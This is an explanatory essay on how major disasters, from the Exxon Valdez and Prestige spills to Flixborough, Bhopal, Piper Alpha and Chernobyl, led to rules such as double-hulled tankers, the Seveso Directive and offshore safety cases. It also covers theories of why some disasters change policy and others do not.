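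A double hull adds a second plate inside the first, with an empty space between them that can hold ballast water when the ship carries no oil. MARPOL's rule for larger tankers requires a gap of up to two metres, according to the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements. If a rock pushes in by less than the width of the gap, water floods the space but the inner plate keeps the oil in.

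Collisions damage the side of the ship, where a single hull performs worse. Oil above the waterline pours out through the hole, while below the waterline heavier seawater flows in and displaces the oil. Double sides add a space that the other ship's bow, or any other object, must crush before it reaches the cargo. In 2009 the double-hulled tanker SKS Satilla struck a submerged oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which tore a huge hole in its side. None of its 41 million gallons of oil escaped, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014).

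A hard enough impact will still breach both hulls. NOAA, the US ocean agency, says double hulls reduce spills especially in low-speed accidents, and the Exxon Valdez was travelling at about 12 knots when it hit a rock pinnacle. A second hull also does little to help if a ship explodes or breaks apart from corrosion. The National Research Council studied 36 designs and projected that replacing a mainly single-hulled fleet would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings but reduce the oil spilled in them by only two thirds, so the remaining spills would be larger on average. Collisions and groundings had caused about 70 per cent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges, so the projected cut in total spillage from these vessels is a little under half.

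### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for fourteen years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. It passed the Oil Pollution Act (OPA 90) within seventeen months, and the act became law on 18 August 1990, a month before the NTSB sent its letter. According to the National Academies, other parts of the act dealt with several of the causes the NTSB identified, including alcohol and drug abuse, crew numbers, traffic services and pilotage. The act also called for at least two escort vessels to accompany large single-hulled tankers through Prince William Sound. Congress extended the escorts to double-hulled tankers in 2010, according to the notes to *Title 46* of the U.S. Code. This is a small example of the safety ratchet, because the better hulls could have been a reason to drop the escorts instead.

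Section 4115 contains the double-hull rule. It applies to ships carrying oil in bulk in American waters, whatever flag they fly. A new tanker needed a double hull if its owner signed the building contract on or after 30 June 1990, or if the yard delivered it in 1994 or later. (Ships of less than 5,000 gross tons, a measure of internal volume, could use another containment system if the government judged it equally effective.)

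Existing ships had to fit double hulls or leave American waters when they reached a certain age. This age limit depended on the ship's size and fell over time. The table gives the limits for single-hulled ships at the start of three years in the schedule.

| Size in gross tons | Age limit in 1995 | Age limit in 2000 | Age limit in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 14,999 | 40 years | 35 years | 25 years |
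| 15,000 to 29,999 | 40 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| 30,000 or more | 28 years | 23 years | 23 years |

Tankers with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, got five more years than those with single hulls. The law also set final dates that applied to ships of any age: 1 January 2010 for single hulls and 1 January 2015 for ships with only a double bottom or double sides. A large single-hulled tanker delivered in 1986, as the Exxon Valdez was, could keep calling at American ports until 2009, twenty years after the accident.

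The law also had a large exemption, which until 2015 let tankers without double hulls unload at a deepwater port or transfer their oil to smaller ships in designated "lightering" zones more than 60 miles offshore. The biggest tankers already unloaded in these ways because they cannot enter the shallow ports of the Gulf of Mexico when full. In the mid-1990s, about 30 per cent of US crude oil imports arrived this way, and the National Research Council expected the share to reach about half within ten years. The exemption kept the largest ships away from the shore, where a spill does most harm, but it also let owners of the largest single-hull tankers avoid the age limits.

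Congress wanted some protection while the old ships remained in service, so the act gave the government twelve months to issue interim rules that made them as safe as was "economically and technologically feasible". The Coast Guard's operational rules, on matters such as surveys and the depth of water under the keel, took effect in November 1996, more than five years late. In January 1997 the Coast Guard decided not to require structural changes, having found none that was both technically and economically feasible. It did not issue its final rule on technical standards for double hulls until March 1995 (Federal Register, 1995), although the double-hull requirement had applied to new contracts since 1990.

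### Liability for spills

OPA 90 also made the owner or operator of a leaking tanker strictly liable for the clean-up and for a wide range of damages, so a claimant does not have to prove negligence. The act capped this liability for large tankers at the greater of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez, about 95,000 gross tons, the cap would have been about $114 million, a small fraction of what the clean-up cost in 1989.

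The liability cap did not protect an owner whose gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of federal safety rules led to the spill, and states could still impose unlimited liability. A federal fund, financed by a tax on oil, could pay up to $1 billion per spill beyond what the owner paid. Ships also had to carry a certificate showing that their owners could meet their liability. Under section 4115, the certificate requirement applied even to tankers transferring oil offshore to ships bound for American ports.

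Unlike a design rule, liability lets owners decide how to prevent a spill. It also gives them a reason to act at once, whereas the phase-out of single hulls took decades. According to the National Academies, the prospect of liability led tanker companies to reconsider how they ran their ships.

### How an American law became a world rule

In the mid-1990s the United States accounted for about 30 per cent of the oil moved by sea worldwide, and foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried more than 99 per cent of its seaborne crude imports. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90) therefore applied mostly to other countries' ships. Anyone ordering a tanker after June 1990 had to pay for a double hull or give up most of the American trade for the life of the ship, which might be 25 years or more. Owners who bought double hulls then had a reason to want their competitors to bear the same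 expense.

In November 1990, three months after the Oil Pollution Act became law, the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement to IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee. Member states adopted two new MARPOL regulations on 6 March 1992, Regulation 13F for new tankers and Regulation 13G for existing ones. The regulations came into force by tacit acceptance on 6 July 1993, sixteen months after adoption, whereas MARPOL itself had taken ten years.

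OPA 90 accepted only double hulls for large ships, but the other members agreed to a more flexible rule. Regulation 13F also accepted a mid-deck design, in which a horizontal deck divides the cargo tanks and double sides protect them. The oil below the deck is shallow enough that its pressure on the bottom is lower than the sea's, so if a rock opens the bottom, water flows in and little oil flows out. IMO could also approve other designs if calculations showed they performed as well as a double hull.

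Regulation 13G was less strict for existing ships than OPA 90. At 25 years, a tanker without protectively placed ballast tanks had to leave certain side or bottom tanks free of oil or use "hydrostatically balanced loading", which means filling the cargo tanks only to a level where the sea's pressure would hold the oil in if the bottom broke. At 30 years, every tanker covered by the regulation had to convert to a double hull or an approved equivalent, or stop carrying oil. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that the rule was phased in slowly because shipyards could not have converted the whole fleet at once without severe disruption to trade.

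| | OPA 90, section 4115 | MARPOL 13F and 13G, as adopted in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| New ships, by contract date | From 30 June 1990 | From 6 July 1993 |
| New ships, by delivery date | From 1 January 1994 | From 6 July 1996 |
| Designs allowed for large new ships | Double hull | Double hull, mid-deck or approved equivalent |
| Existing ships covered | All sizes, with later dates for the smallest | Crude carriers from 20,000 deadweight tons, product carriers from 30,000 |
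| Phase-out begins | January 1995 | July 1995 |
| Age limit for the largest single hulls | 28 years, falling to 23 by 2000 | 30 years |
| Final date for single hulls | 2010, or 2015 under the offshore exemption | None, though the last would reach 30 in 2026 |

The United States did not accept the loading and structural parts of 13G, but this made little difference to most ships because OPA 90 already excluded them by the age of 25. However, a large single-hulled tanker that complied with 13G could trade worldwide until it was 30, and the offshore exemption let it carry oil to an American deepwater port or lightering zone until 2015. The National Research Council concluded that the two sets of rules together had "virtually nullified" OPA 90's age limits for large single-hulled tankers.

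The Exxon Valdez spill led Congress to exclude new single-hulled tankers from the American market, and the size of that market seems to be much of the reason other countries then accepted the MARPOL amendments of 1992. The spill itself is a less likely reason, because it polluted only American waters and the other members of IMO had rejected double bottoms after earlier American spills.

### The Erika and the Prestige

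At the end of 1994, only about a tenth of the world's tankers had double hulls, and Regulation 13G allowed most of the rest to stay in service for years. Ships too old to carry oil to the United States could still carry it to Europe.

The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled heavy fuel oil onto the French coast. French and Maltese investigators blamed age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys. Phasing out single-hull tankers was a convenient way to get rid of old ships, although a second hull was not an obvious remedy for structural failure.

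On 21 March 2000, three months after the sinking, the European Commission proposed a faster timetable for ships using EU ports. The proposal divided single-hulled tankers into three categories, with final dates of 2005, 2010 and 2015. Category 1 covered large tankers without protectively placed ballast tanks, mostly built before 1982. Category 2 covered large tankers with such tanks, and category 3 covered smaller tankers, down to 600 deadweight tons.

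Governments weakened the plan during negotiations. IMO adopted a revised 13G in April 2001, and the EU passed a matching regulation in February 2002. These moved the final date for category 1 from the proposed 2005 to 2007, and for category 2 from 2010 to 2015. The Commission had wanted category 1 ships to retire at 23, but the agreed limits ran from 26 to 30 years. The agreed rules also left out tankers of less than 5,000 deadweight tons. (IMO's own account dates the entry into force of the 2001 amendments to September 2003. A news report at the time by edie gave September 2002, which is also when the EU regulation began to apply.)

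The Prestige, another category 1 tanker, sank off Galicia in November 2002 with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil aboard. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), the Prestige and the Erika were each 26 years old when they were lost, and the timetable agreed after the Erika would have retired the Prestige in March 2005. The 23-year limit that governments had rejected would have excluded the Prestige from EU ports. That limit might not have prevented the spill, because the ship was passing Spain on its way from the Baltic to Asia, and only a worldwide rule could reliably have stopped such a voyage.

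The Commission published its new proposal on 20 December, about a month after the sinking, and largely restored the plan of 2000. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003) went further and brought the final date for smaller tankers forward from 2015 to 2010. From 21 October 2003, it also banned single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy grades of oil to or from EU ports. Spain had by then passed its own entry ban, according to Steamship Mutual (2003), another shipowners' insurer.

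The EU then adopted its own regulation, as the United States had done in 1990. EU ports handled about 28 per cent of the world's tanker trade, and the regulation committed EU governments to seeking similar rules at IMO. IMO's committee held an extra session in December 2003 and adopted the same final dates as the EU, along with a worldwide ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers, with some exceptions. The amendments took effect on 5 April 2005.

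| Type of single-hulled tanker | 1992 rule | After the Erika (2001) | After the Prestige (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1: large, no protective ballast tanks | At 30 years | 2007 at the latest | 2005 at the latest |
| Category 2: large, with protective ballast tanks | At 30 years | 2015 at the latest | 2010 at the latest |
| Category 3: smaller tankers | Not covered | 2015 at the latest | 2010 at the latest |

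These two disasters fit the claim that accidents determine when a rule takes effect. Efthimios Mitropoulos, then IMO's secretary-general, said in an interview carried by MarineLink that states had already accepted the principle of phasing out single hulls before the Prestige sank. Owners were also well into replacing the fleet. Double hulls made up 6 per cent of it in 1991 and 51 per cent at the end of 2002, according to figures from the tanker owners' association that the Commission cited. But the Prestige disaster affected more than timing, because it also led to a new MARPOL ban on carrying heavy oil in single hulls.

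A flag state could let a category 2 or 3 tanker operate past the 2010 deadline, until 2015 or until the ship turned 25, whichever came first, if it passed a special structural inspection. Port states could refuse to admit these ships. In November 2009, about 820 single-hulled tankers remained, including 90 very large crude carriers, according to industry estimates in IMO's *Contexte sur les pétroliers à double coque*.

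The last US exemptions for single-hulled tankers expired on 1 January 2015, almost 26 years after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Ten years before they expired, the Athos I, a single-hulled tanker that was still allowed to operate, struck a submerged anchor in the Delaware River near Philadelphia and spilled more than 263,000 gallons of crude oil.

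## Chemical plants, oil platforms and nuclear reactors

The rules that followed the Titanic and the Exxon Valdez mostly required shipowners to fit equipment or structures such as lifeboats, radios, bulkheads and second hulls. Industrial disasters have also produced many such rules, but a few led governments to change their approach and make operators work out what could go wrong and justify their precautions to an inspector, or disclose which chemicals they held. Barrell (1992), who ran Britain's offshore safety division when he wrote *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, suggests that it often takes a major accident to prompt a fundamental review of this kind.

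### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, made an ingredient of nylon by blowing air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of reactors. In March 1974 the staff found a long crack in one reactor, so they removed that reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe.

The openings on either side were at different heights, so the pipe had bends, and a bellows (a flexible, corrugated section) joined each end to a reactor. Pressure inside the pipe pushed on its two ends along different lines, which tended to twist it out of place. According to the court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), this put a sideways force of about 2.8 tonnes on the bellows, which should not normally bear any. Nobody at Nypro recognised that the bypass posed a design problem. The post of works engineer was vacant, and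 the senior staff were chemical engineers.

The pipe held for two months, then gave way on 1 June. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. It was a Saturday, and many more people would have been on site on a weekday.

The law covered only parts of this danger. Local authorities licensed the storage of flammable liquids under a 1928 act, but Nypro had licences for 8,500 gallons and was storing about 434,000. The inquiry found that the unlicensed storage had no effect on the accident, though it called such a licensing system useless. The regulations on modifying steam boilers did not apply to pressurised systems full of hazardous chemicals.

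The inquiry recommended that companies design and test any modification to the same standard as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect it before the plant restarts. It left wider questions, such as where to put control rooms and factories, to an expert committee that the government had announced within four weeks of the explosion. In 1976 that committee proposed a strategy that *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) summarises as identifying dangerous sites, preventing accidents at them, and limiting the harm from any that still happen.

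The thinking behind this strategy predated the explosion. In 1972 a planned review of workplace safety under Lord Robens concluded that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals. A bill based on the review was already before Parliament when the Flixborough plant exploded, and it became law two months later. The disaster directed these general principles towards accidents that could destroy a whole plant and damage the towns around it.

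### Seveso and the European directive

In July 1976, before Britain had turned the committee's strategy into regulations, a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Nobody died immediately, but the authorities began evacuating residents about two weeks later. Williams (1992) reports almost 2,000 hectares of contaminated land and more than 70,000 dead animals.

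The European Community adopted what became known as the Seveso Directive in June 1982, six years after the Seveso release and eight years after Flixborough. The directive had a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. The preamble to *Council Directive 82/501/EEC of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982) cites recent accidents and also says that differing national rules could distort competition.

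The directive obliged member states to impose several duties on manufacturers:

- They had to be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they had identified their major hazards and taken suitable precautions.
- If they held more than a set quantity of a listed substance, they had to send the authorities a description of the site, the ways a major accident could happen and their emergency plans.
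- Before making a modification that could significantly affect these hazards, they had to revise their precautions and, where necessary, tell the authorities.
- They had to report major accidents immediately, and governments passed the details to a European register.

People living near the larger sites also had to be told what to do in an accident. The duty on modifications addresses the kind of mistake that destroyed the Flixborough plant, while the duty to inform neighbours would have mattered more at Seveso.

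This changed the kind of regulation as well as its strictness, because a manufacturer could no longer satisfy the authorities just by following a list of technical rules. However, negotiators used the quantity thresholds to limit the number of sites covered, to avoid overstretching the authorities. Williams points out that a serious accident could still happen at a site outside the directive's scope. Existing plants also had until July 1989, fifteen years after Flixborough, to supply the full description.

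Later accidents mostly extended this system. The Community amended the directive in March 1987, after the Bhopal disaster in India, and again in 1988, after a fire at the Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland poisoned the Rhine. Umweltbundesamt's *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019) also links revisions to explosions at Enschede in the Netherlands and Toulouse in France. Two complete rewrites had less to do with any single accident. The European Commission proposed the first after ten years' experience with the original directive, according to CORDIS's *Control of major accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, and it became binding on industry in February 1999. The second, adopted in 2012, largely adapted the directive to a new EU system for classifying chemicals.

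The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the European database recorded 62 major accidents at such sites between 2019 and 2022, or about 16 a year. (The Commission's figure of 22 a year seems to include near misses.) The Commission treats the low number as evidence that the directive works, but nobody can tell from the count alone how many accidents there would have been without it. Enforcement is also incomplete. In 2022, the authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the emergency plans for areas around the most hazardous sites within the previous three years.

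### Bhopal and the American laws

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. The gas killed thousands of people in the crowded districts nearby. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company.

After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India passed a broad environmental protection act in 1986, and in 1987 amended its factory law to cover the siting of hazardous plants, emergency plans and disclosure to workers and neighbours. Some of the disaster's strongest legal effects came in the United States, although nobody had died there. Union Carbide made the same gas, methyl isocyanate, at Institute, West Virginia, so Americans could easily imagine a similar accident at home. In August 1985 a leak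 of a different chemical at Institute sent more than a hundred people to hospital.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after the Bhopal disaster. Companies must tell state and local officials which hazardous chemicals they hold and report dangerous releases at once. Local committees use this information to write emergency plans. Many factories must also report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The act relies on embarrassment and pressure from neighbours rather than limits on these releases, which was a departure from setting technical standards.

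Duties to prevent accidents came later, in the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990. In October 1989, an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers. The amendments gave companies a general duty to prevent accidental releases and to limit the harm from any release. They also required regulators to write detailed rules on process safety and risk-management plans, and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents. Companies did not have to submit the risk-management plans until June 1999, more than fourteen years after Bhopal.

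### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas exploded in its compression module. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the night shift had most likely started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The system of written permits and shift handovers that should have prevented this had also failed in a fatal accident in 1987, for which the operator, Occidental, had paid a fine.

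The first explosion started fires that spread, and gas from pipelines connected to the platform fed them. The automatic fire pumps had been switched to manual. Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block for instructions to leave, which never came. In all, 167 men died. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that an instruction to escape by any available means might have saved many of those in the block (Hansard, 1990).

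Britain already had offshore safety rules, some of them prompted by an earlier disaster. After the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, a 1971 act put a manager in charge of safety on each installation, with powers like those of a ship's captain. Later regulations covered matters such as emergency procedures and construction. But Britain's 1984 rules for hazardous chemical plants, which implemented the Seveso Directive, did not apply offshore.

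In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne had recommended a goal-setting approach to offshore safety and a single responsible agency. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, asked Wakeham to confirm Cullen's finding that governments had done virtually nothing about these recommendations in the eight years before the disaster. He added that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the government had followed the Burgoyne majority's advice to leave safety with his department, and that the number of inspectors had since doubled to 60.

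Cullen published 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them the same day. In April 1991 it moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator. The central regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, nearly five years after the disaster.

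### How a safety case works

A prescriptive rule specifies exactly what a company must do. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1965 British regulation that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device. A goal-setting rule specifies the result, such as securely fencing every dangerous part of a machine, and lets the company choose the method. Vielvoye (1990) reported that Cullen criticised the existing offshore rules for imposing solutions rather than objectives.

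Cullen's main remedy was the safety case, a documented argument by the operator that its installation is safe enough to run. The process has five steps:

1. The operator identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, and assesses how likely each one is and what harm it could do.
2. It describes its precautions, including equipment, management, a temporary refuge for the crew and ways to escape.
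3. It demonstrates that these precautions reduce the risk to people to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable".
4. Inspectors challenge the argument and either accept or reject it. A new installation cannot start work without an accepted case.
5. The operator must then run the installation as the case describes. It audits its own management, inspectors check the results, and it revises the case as conditions change.

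An operator can reject a precaution as not "reasonably practicable" if it proves that the cost would be far out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Suppose a stronger fire wall would halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years the wall would save 50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 lives on average. If the wall cost £50,000, or £1 million per life saved, the operator would struggle to justify leaving it out. If it cost £5 million, or £100 million per life saved, the inspectors might agree that it was unnecessary. Such estimates are often uncertain, and Barrell warned against using them mechanically or as a substitute for engineering judgement.

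Formal acceptance was the main difference from the onshore system. British chemical companies had to give the regulator certain information about their hazards, while offshore operators also had to demonstrate that their precautions were adequate. Some in the industry objected. Barrell answered that it made no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. He also argued that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and couldn't easily get away.

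Operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs. Only one was late, by a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. Preparing the safety cases led some companies to make expensive changes. Wilkinson describes one operator that moved its accommodation to a separate structure, 70 metres from the main platforms, and another that spent about £6 million after finding long stretches of pipework without emergency shutdown valves.

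The safety case method depends heavily on the regulator, because an operator can write a persuasive case for a badly run platform. Wilkinson says inspectors have found installations in worse condition than their documents suggested. He therefore considers it essential to have a competent, independent regulator with the power to stop operations. Without one, the only assurance of safety would come from the company itself. By 2018, some British safety engineers were complaining that safety cases had become a box-ticking exercise.

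### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area.

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission led to reforms of operator training, emergency planning and control room design. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, within nine months of the accident, which added a new kind of oversight alongside the government's. The institute inspects its members' plants and shares their performance ratings with the other members, so the managers of a poorly run plant have to answer to their peers.

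No treaty followed, because the harm had stayed inside one country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, reviewed its voluntary safety standards. From 1982 it also sent teams of experts to inspect plants, but only when the host government asked.

Chernobyl showed that domestic reform could not ensure that other countries were warned of a nuclear accident. After a reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, states adopted two conventions through the IAEA. Under the first, a government must immediately notify any country that a radioactive release could affect, and report when and where the accident happened and what is known about the release. The second sets out how states request and provide help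 in a nuclear emergency.

The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986, partly because it needed the consent of only three states. But neither convention set standards for designing or running a reactor. States did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. It relies on governments reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties for poor performance. In 1989, reactor operators set up a worldwide association, modelled on the American institute, to inspect one another's plants.

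On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Like Chernobyl, the accident received the highest rating on the international scale. That September, IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan that encouraged governments to reassess their plants' defences against extreme natural events and to invite outside reviews. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 treaty to include stronger design requirements, but in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration of principles that did not change the treaty.

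Japan itself went much further. In September 2012 it moved nuclear regulation from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to a new independent authority. From July 2013, existing reactors had to meet new safety standards before they could restart.

### New methods and added requirements

The table separates the disasters that changed how governments or industries supervised safety from those that mainly added duties to an existing system.

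| Disaster | Main result | Time taken | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough and Seveso | Seveso Directive, 1982 | 8 and 6 years | New method: operators must identify hazards and justify precautions |
| Bhopal, in Europe | Amended directive, 1987 | 2 years | Added requirements |
| Bhopal, in the US | Disclosure law, 1986 | 22 months | New method: public information |
| Piper Alpha | Safety case rules in force, 1993 | Nearly 5 years | New method offshore: the regulator must accept the operator's case |
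| Three Mile Island | Industry inspection body, 1979 | 9 months | New method: inspection by peers |
| Chernobyl | Two conventions, 1986 | 5 months | New duties between states, but none on reactor design |
| Fukushima | IAEA action plan, 2011 | 6 months | No binding international change, though Japan replaced its regulator |

The measures that followed disasters most quickly either left the operation of plants to voluntary bodies or did not address it. Rules that required companies to examine and change their own plants took years to write, and often years more to apply to existing sites.

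Most of the methods that spread after these disasters also existed before them. British nuclear plants need a licence under a 1965 act, and one of the licence's standard conditions is an adequate safety case. In the United States, Philadelphia and New Jersey had passed right-to-know laws on hazardous chemicals before the Bhopal leak.

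## Whether a disaster is enough, and whether one is needed

American officials asked for double bottoms on tankers sixteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and Philadelphia had a right-to-know law before the leak at Bhopal. Examples like these suggest that disasters mostly trigger the adoption of rules that somebody has already prepared. On this view, if one accident had not triggered the rule, another would have.

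Matejova (2024) observes in *Environmental Disasters and Political Activism* that social scientists have taken little interest in particular disasters because they regard triggers as interchangeable. She disagrees, and argues that where a disaster happens and what it damages can decide whether anything changes. A rule often existed in draft before the accident, but it is much less clear that any other large accident would have got it passed.

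### Problems, solutions and politics

The best-known account of how a draft becomes law comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, published in 1984. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise as follows:

- The problem stream consists of the troubles competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from statistics, from reviews of existing programmes and from crises.
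- The policy stream consists of proposed solutions.
- The politics stream consists of which party governs, what interest groups want and what elected officials take the national mood to be.

A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and someone has to join them by promoting a particular proposal at the right moment. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream, by giving a neglected problem what Kingdon called "a little push". It can also change the politics by making it embarrassing to oppose a rule. It does less to supply solutions, because the public and the press usually lose interest before anyone could design, cost and negotiate a complicated rule from scratch.

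The American rule on tankers fits this well. Officials had known of the problem and had a design rule to propose for years, but until 1989 they lacked enough political support to impose it without other countries.

If Kingdon is right, the rule that passes after a disaster is one that was ready, which may not be the one that best fits the cause. Double hulls did not address the tiredness and understaffing behind the Exxon Valdez grounding, and they were not an obvious remedy for the corrosion that broke up the Erika, but both times a proposal for them already existed. They were still useful, but an advocate of another remedy would have needed to have it drafted by the time of the accident.

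Kingdon's account is also too easy to apply after the event. A historian can say that the streams had met if a rule passed, or that the politics were not right if it failed. To test the account, someone has to decide which disasters count before looking at what followed them.

### Birkland's comparison of four kinds of disaster

DeLeo and colleagues, who include Thomas Birkland, call Kingdon's definition of a focusing event imprecise. Birkland's definition covers *potential* focusing events, so a disaster can qualify and still lead to nothing. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. Most of these criteria can be measured, for instance by counting deaths, damaged property or the people living in the affected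 area.

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, used this definition to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, asking when such events gain attention in American politics and what kind of debate follows. A later study by DeLeo and colleagues shows how such a test can work. For each quarter from 1995 to 2020, they counted the entries in the *Congressional Record* and the stories in the *New York Times* that mentioned infectious diseases such as SARS, Ebola and COVID-19. They then used a count regression to estimate how much of that attention the number of cases could explain. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both Congress and the press, but at the time of writing they found little sign that governments had learned lessons they could apply to the next outbreak.

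Birkland's main finding is that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. Oil on a beach is visible and nobody defends it, and public outrage after the Exxon Valdez ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill legislation. The effects of Three Mile Island were harder to see, and the accident happened in a field where supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched, so it had less concrete results. (Birkland was studying the political agenda, where the inspection body that nuclear companies set up among themselves would hardly register.)

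The deadlock over oil spills is a good test of the trigger view because it lasted through several disasters. American law covered spills through separate acts for particular activities and places, and bills to combine them kept failing, partly because of disagreement over whether a federal law should override the stricter liability rules of some states. In the 1970s the tankers Corinthos and Argo Merchant spilled oil near Delaware and off Massachusetts, and Congress still did not agree, which suggests that disasters are not interchangeable as triggers.

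Matejova thinks the Exxon Valdez succeeded where they failed largely because of its setting. Many Americans thought of Alaska as their last unspoiled frontier, and the spill also damaged the livelihoods of indigenous communities. Newspapers could also tell a simple story of guilt about the captain, who had been drinking. She finds something similar in two earlier spills. The Torrey Canyon's oil reached 40 holiday beaches in a region that earned about £100 million a year from tourism. The well that blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969 fouled a coast where wealthy and well-connected people lived. Richard Nixon had taken office a few days earlier and had not focused on the environment in his campaign, but within a year he signed the National Environmental Policy Act.

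Matejova's explanation has the same problem as Kingdon's, because people can usually find something special about a place after it has become famous. Her explanation is more convincing when the comparison includes forgotten disasters.

DeLeo and colleagues add a qualification from research on floods, which suggests that single events tend not to open windows for policy change and that experience has to accumulate. The Exxon Valdez spill was not quite a single event in this sense, because other tankers spilled oil in American waters while Congress was still negotiating. One was the American Trader, off southern California in February 1990.

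### Large disasters that changed little

The Exxon Valdez spill was modest by volume, at 35,000 to 40,000 tons according to the Los Angeles Times' *Worst Oil Spills*. The largest recorded spill from a ship came from the Atlantic Empress, a fully loaded tanker that collided with another, the Aegean Captain, in a tropical rainstorm off Tobago on 19 July 1979. Salvors towed the burning ship out to sea, where it exploded and eventually sank on 2 August. *ATLANTIC EMPRESS, West Indies, 1979*, an account by ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation, estimates that it lost 287,000 tonnes of oil, seven or eight times as much as the Exxon Valdez. Nobody studied the environmental effects, so we don't know how much of the oil burned and how much sank.

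Twelve years later the ABT Summer exploded while carrying 260,000 tonnes of crude from Iran to Rotterdam. It burned for three days and sank so far out in the Atlantic that searchers never found the wreck. According to ITOPF's *ABT SUMMER, off Angola, 1991*, observers expected the high seas to break up most of the oil.

The table compares these two with the Exxon Valdez and the ferry Doña Paz, which collided with a small tanker in the Philippines in December 1987.

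| Disaster | Size | Place | Who or what it harmed | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 35,000 to 40,000 tons of oil | Aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska | More than 1,100 miles of coast | OPA 90, then double hulls under MARPOL |
| Atlantic Empress, 1979 | 287,000 tonnes of oil | Collision 10 miles off Tobago; sank far offshore | 26 sailors killed; very minor pollution on shore | None apparent |
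| ABT Summer, 1991 | 260,000 tonnes of oil | About 900 miles off Angola | 5 of 32 crew killed; little or no expected damage to the environment | None apparent |
| Doña Paz, 1987 | More than 4,000 deaths, on the usual estimate | Tablas Strait, Philippines | Passengers on a domestic ferry | No binding international rule |

The death toll for the Atlantic Empress comes from *Atlantic Empress/Aegean Captain*, a record kept by Cedre, a French centre for research on water pollution. The record's figure for the spill is slightly lower, at 276,000 tonnes.

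States adopted the double-hull rule in March 1992, nine months after the ABT Summer sank, but the timing is probably a coincidence. The United States had proposed the rule in November 1990, six months before the ship exploded.

The amount of oil spilled is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule will follow. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2023* says that some names on its list of the largest spills may be unfamiliar because the oil never reached a coast. The Amoco Cadiz, which lost 223,000 tonnes off Brittany in 1978, is fourth on the list and the first whose spill clearly changed the law. Crew deaths don't explain the difference either, since thirty-one sailors died on the Atlantic Empress and the ABT Summer, and nobody died when the Exxon Valdez hit the reef.

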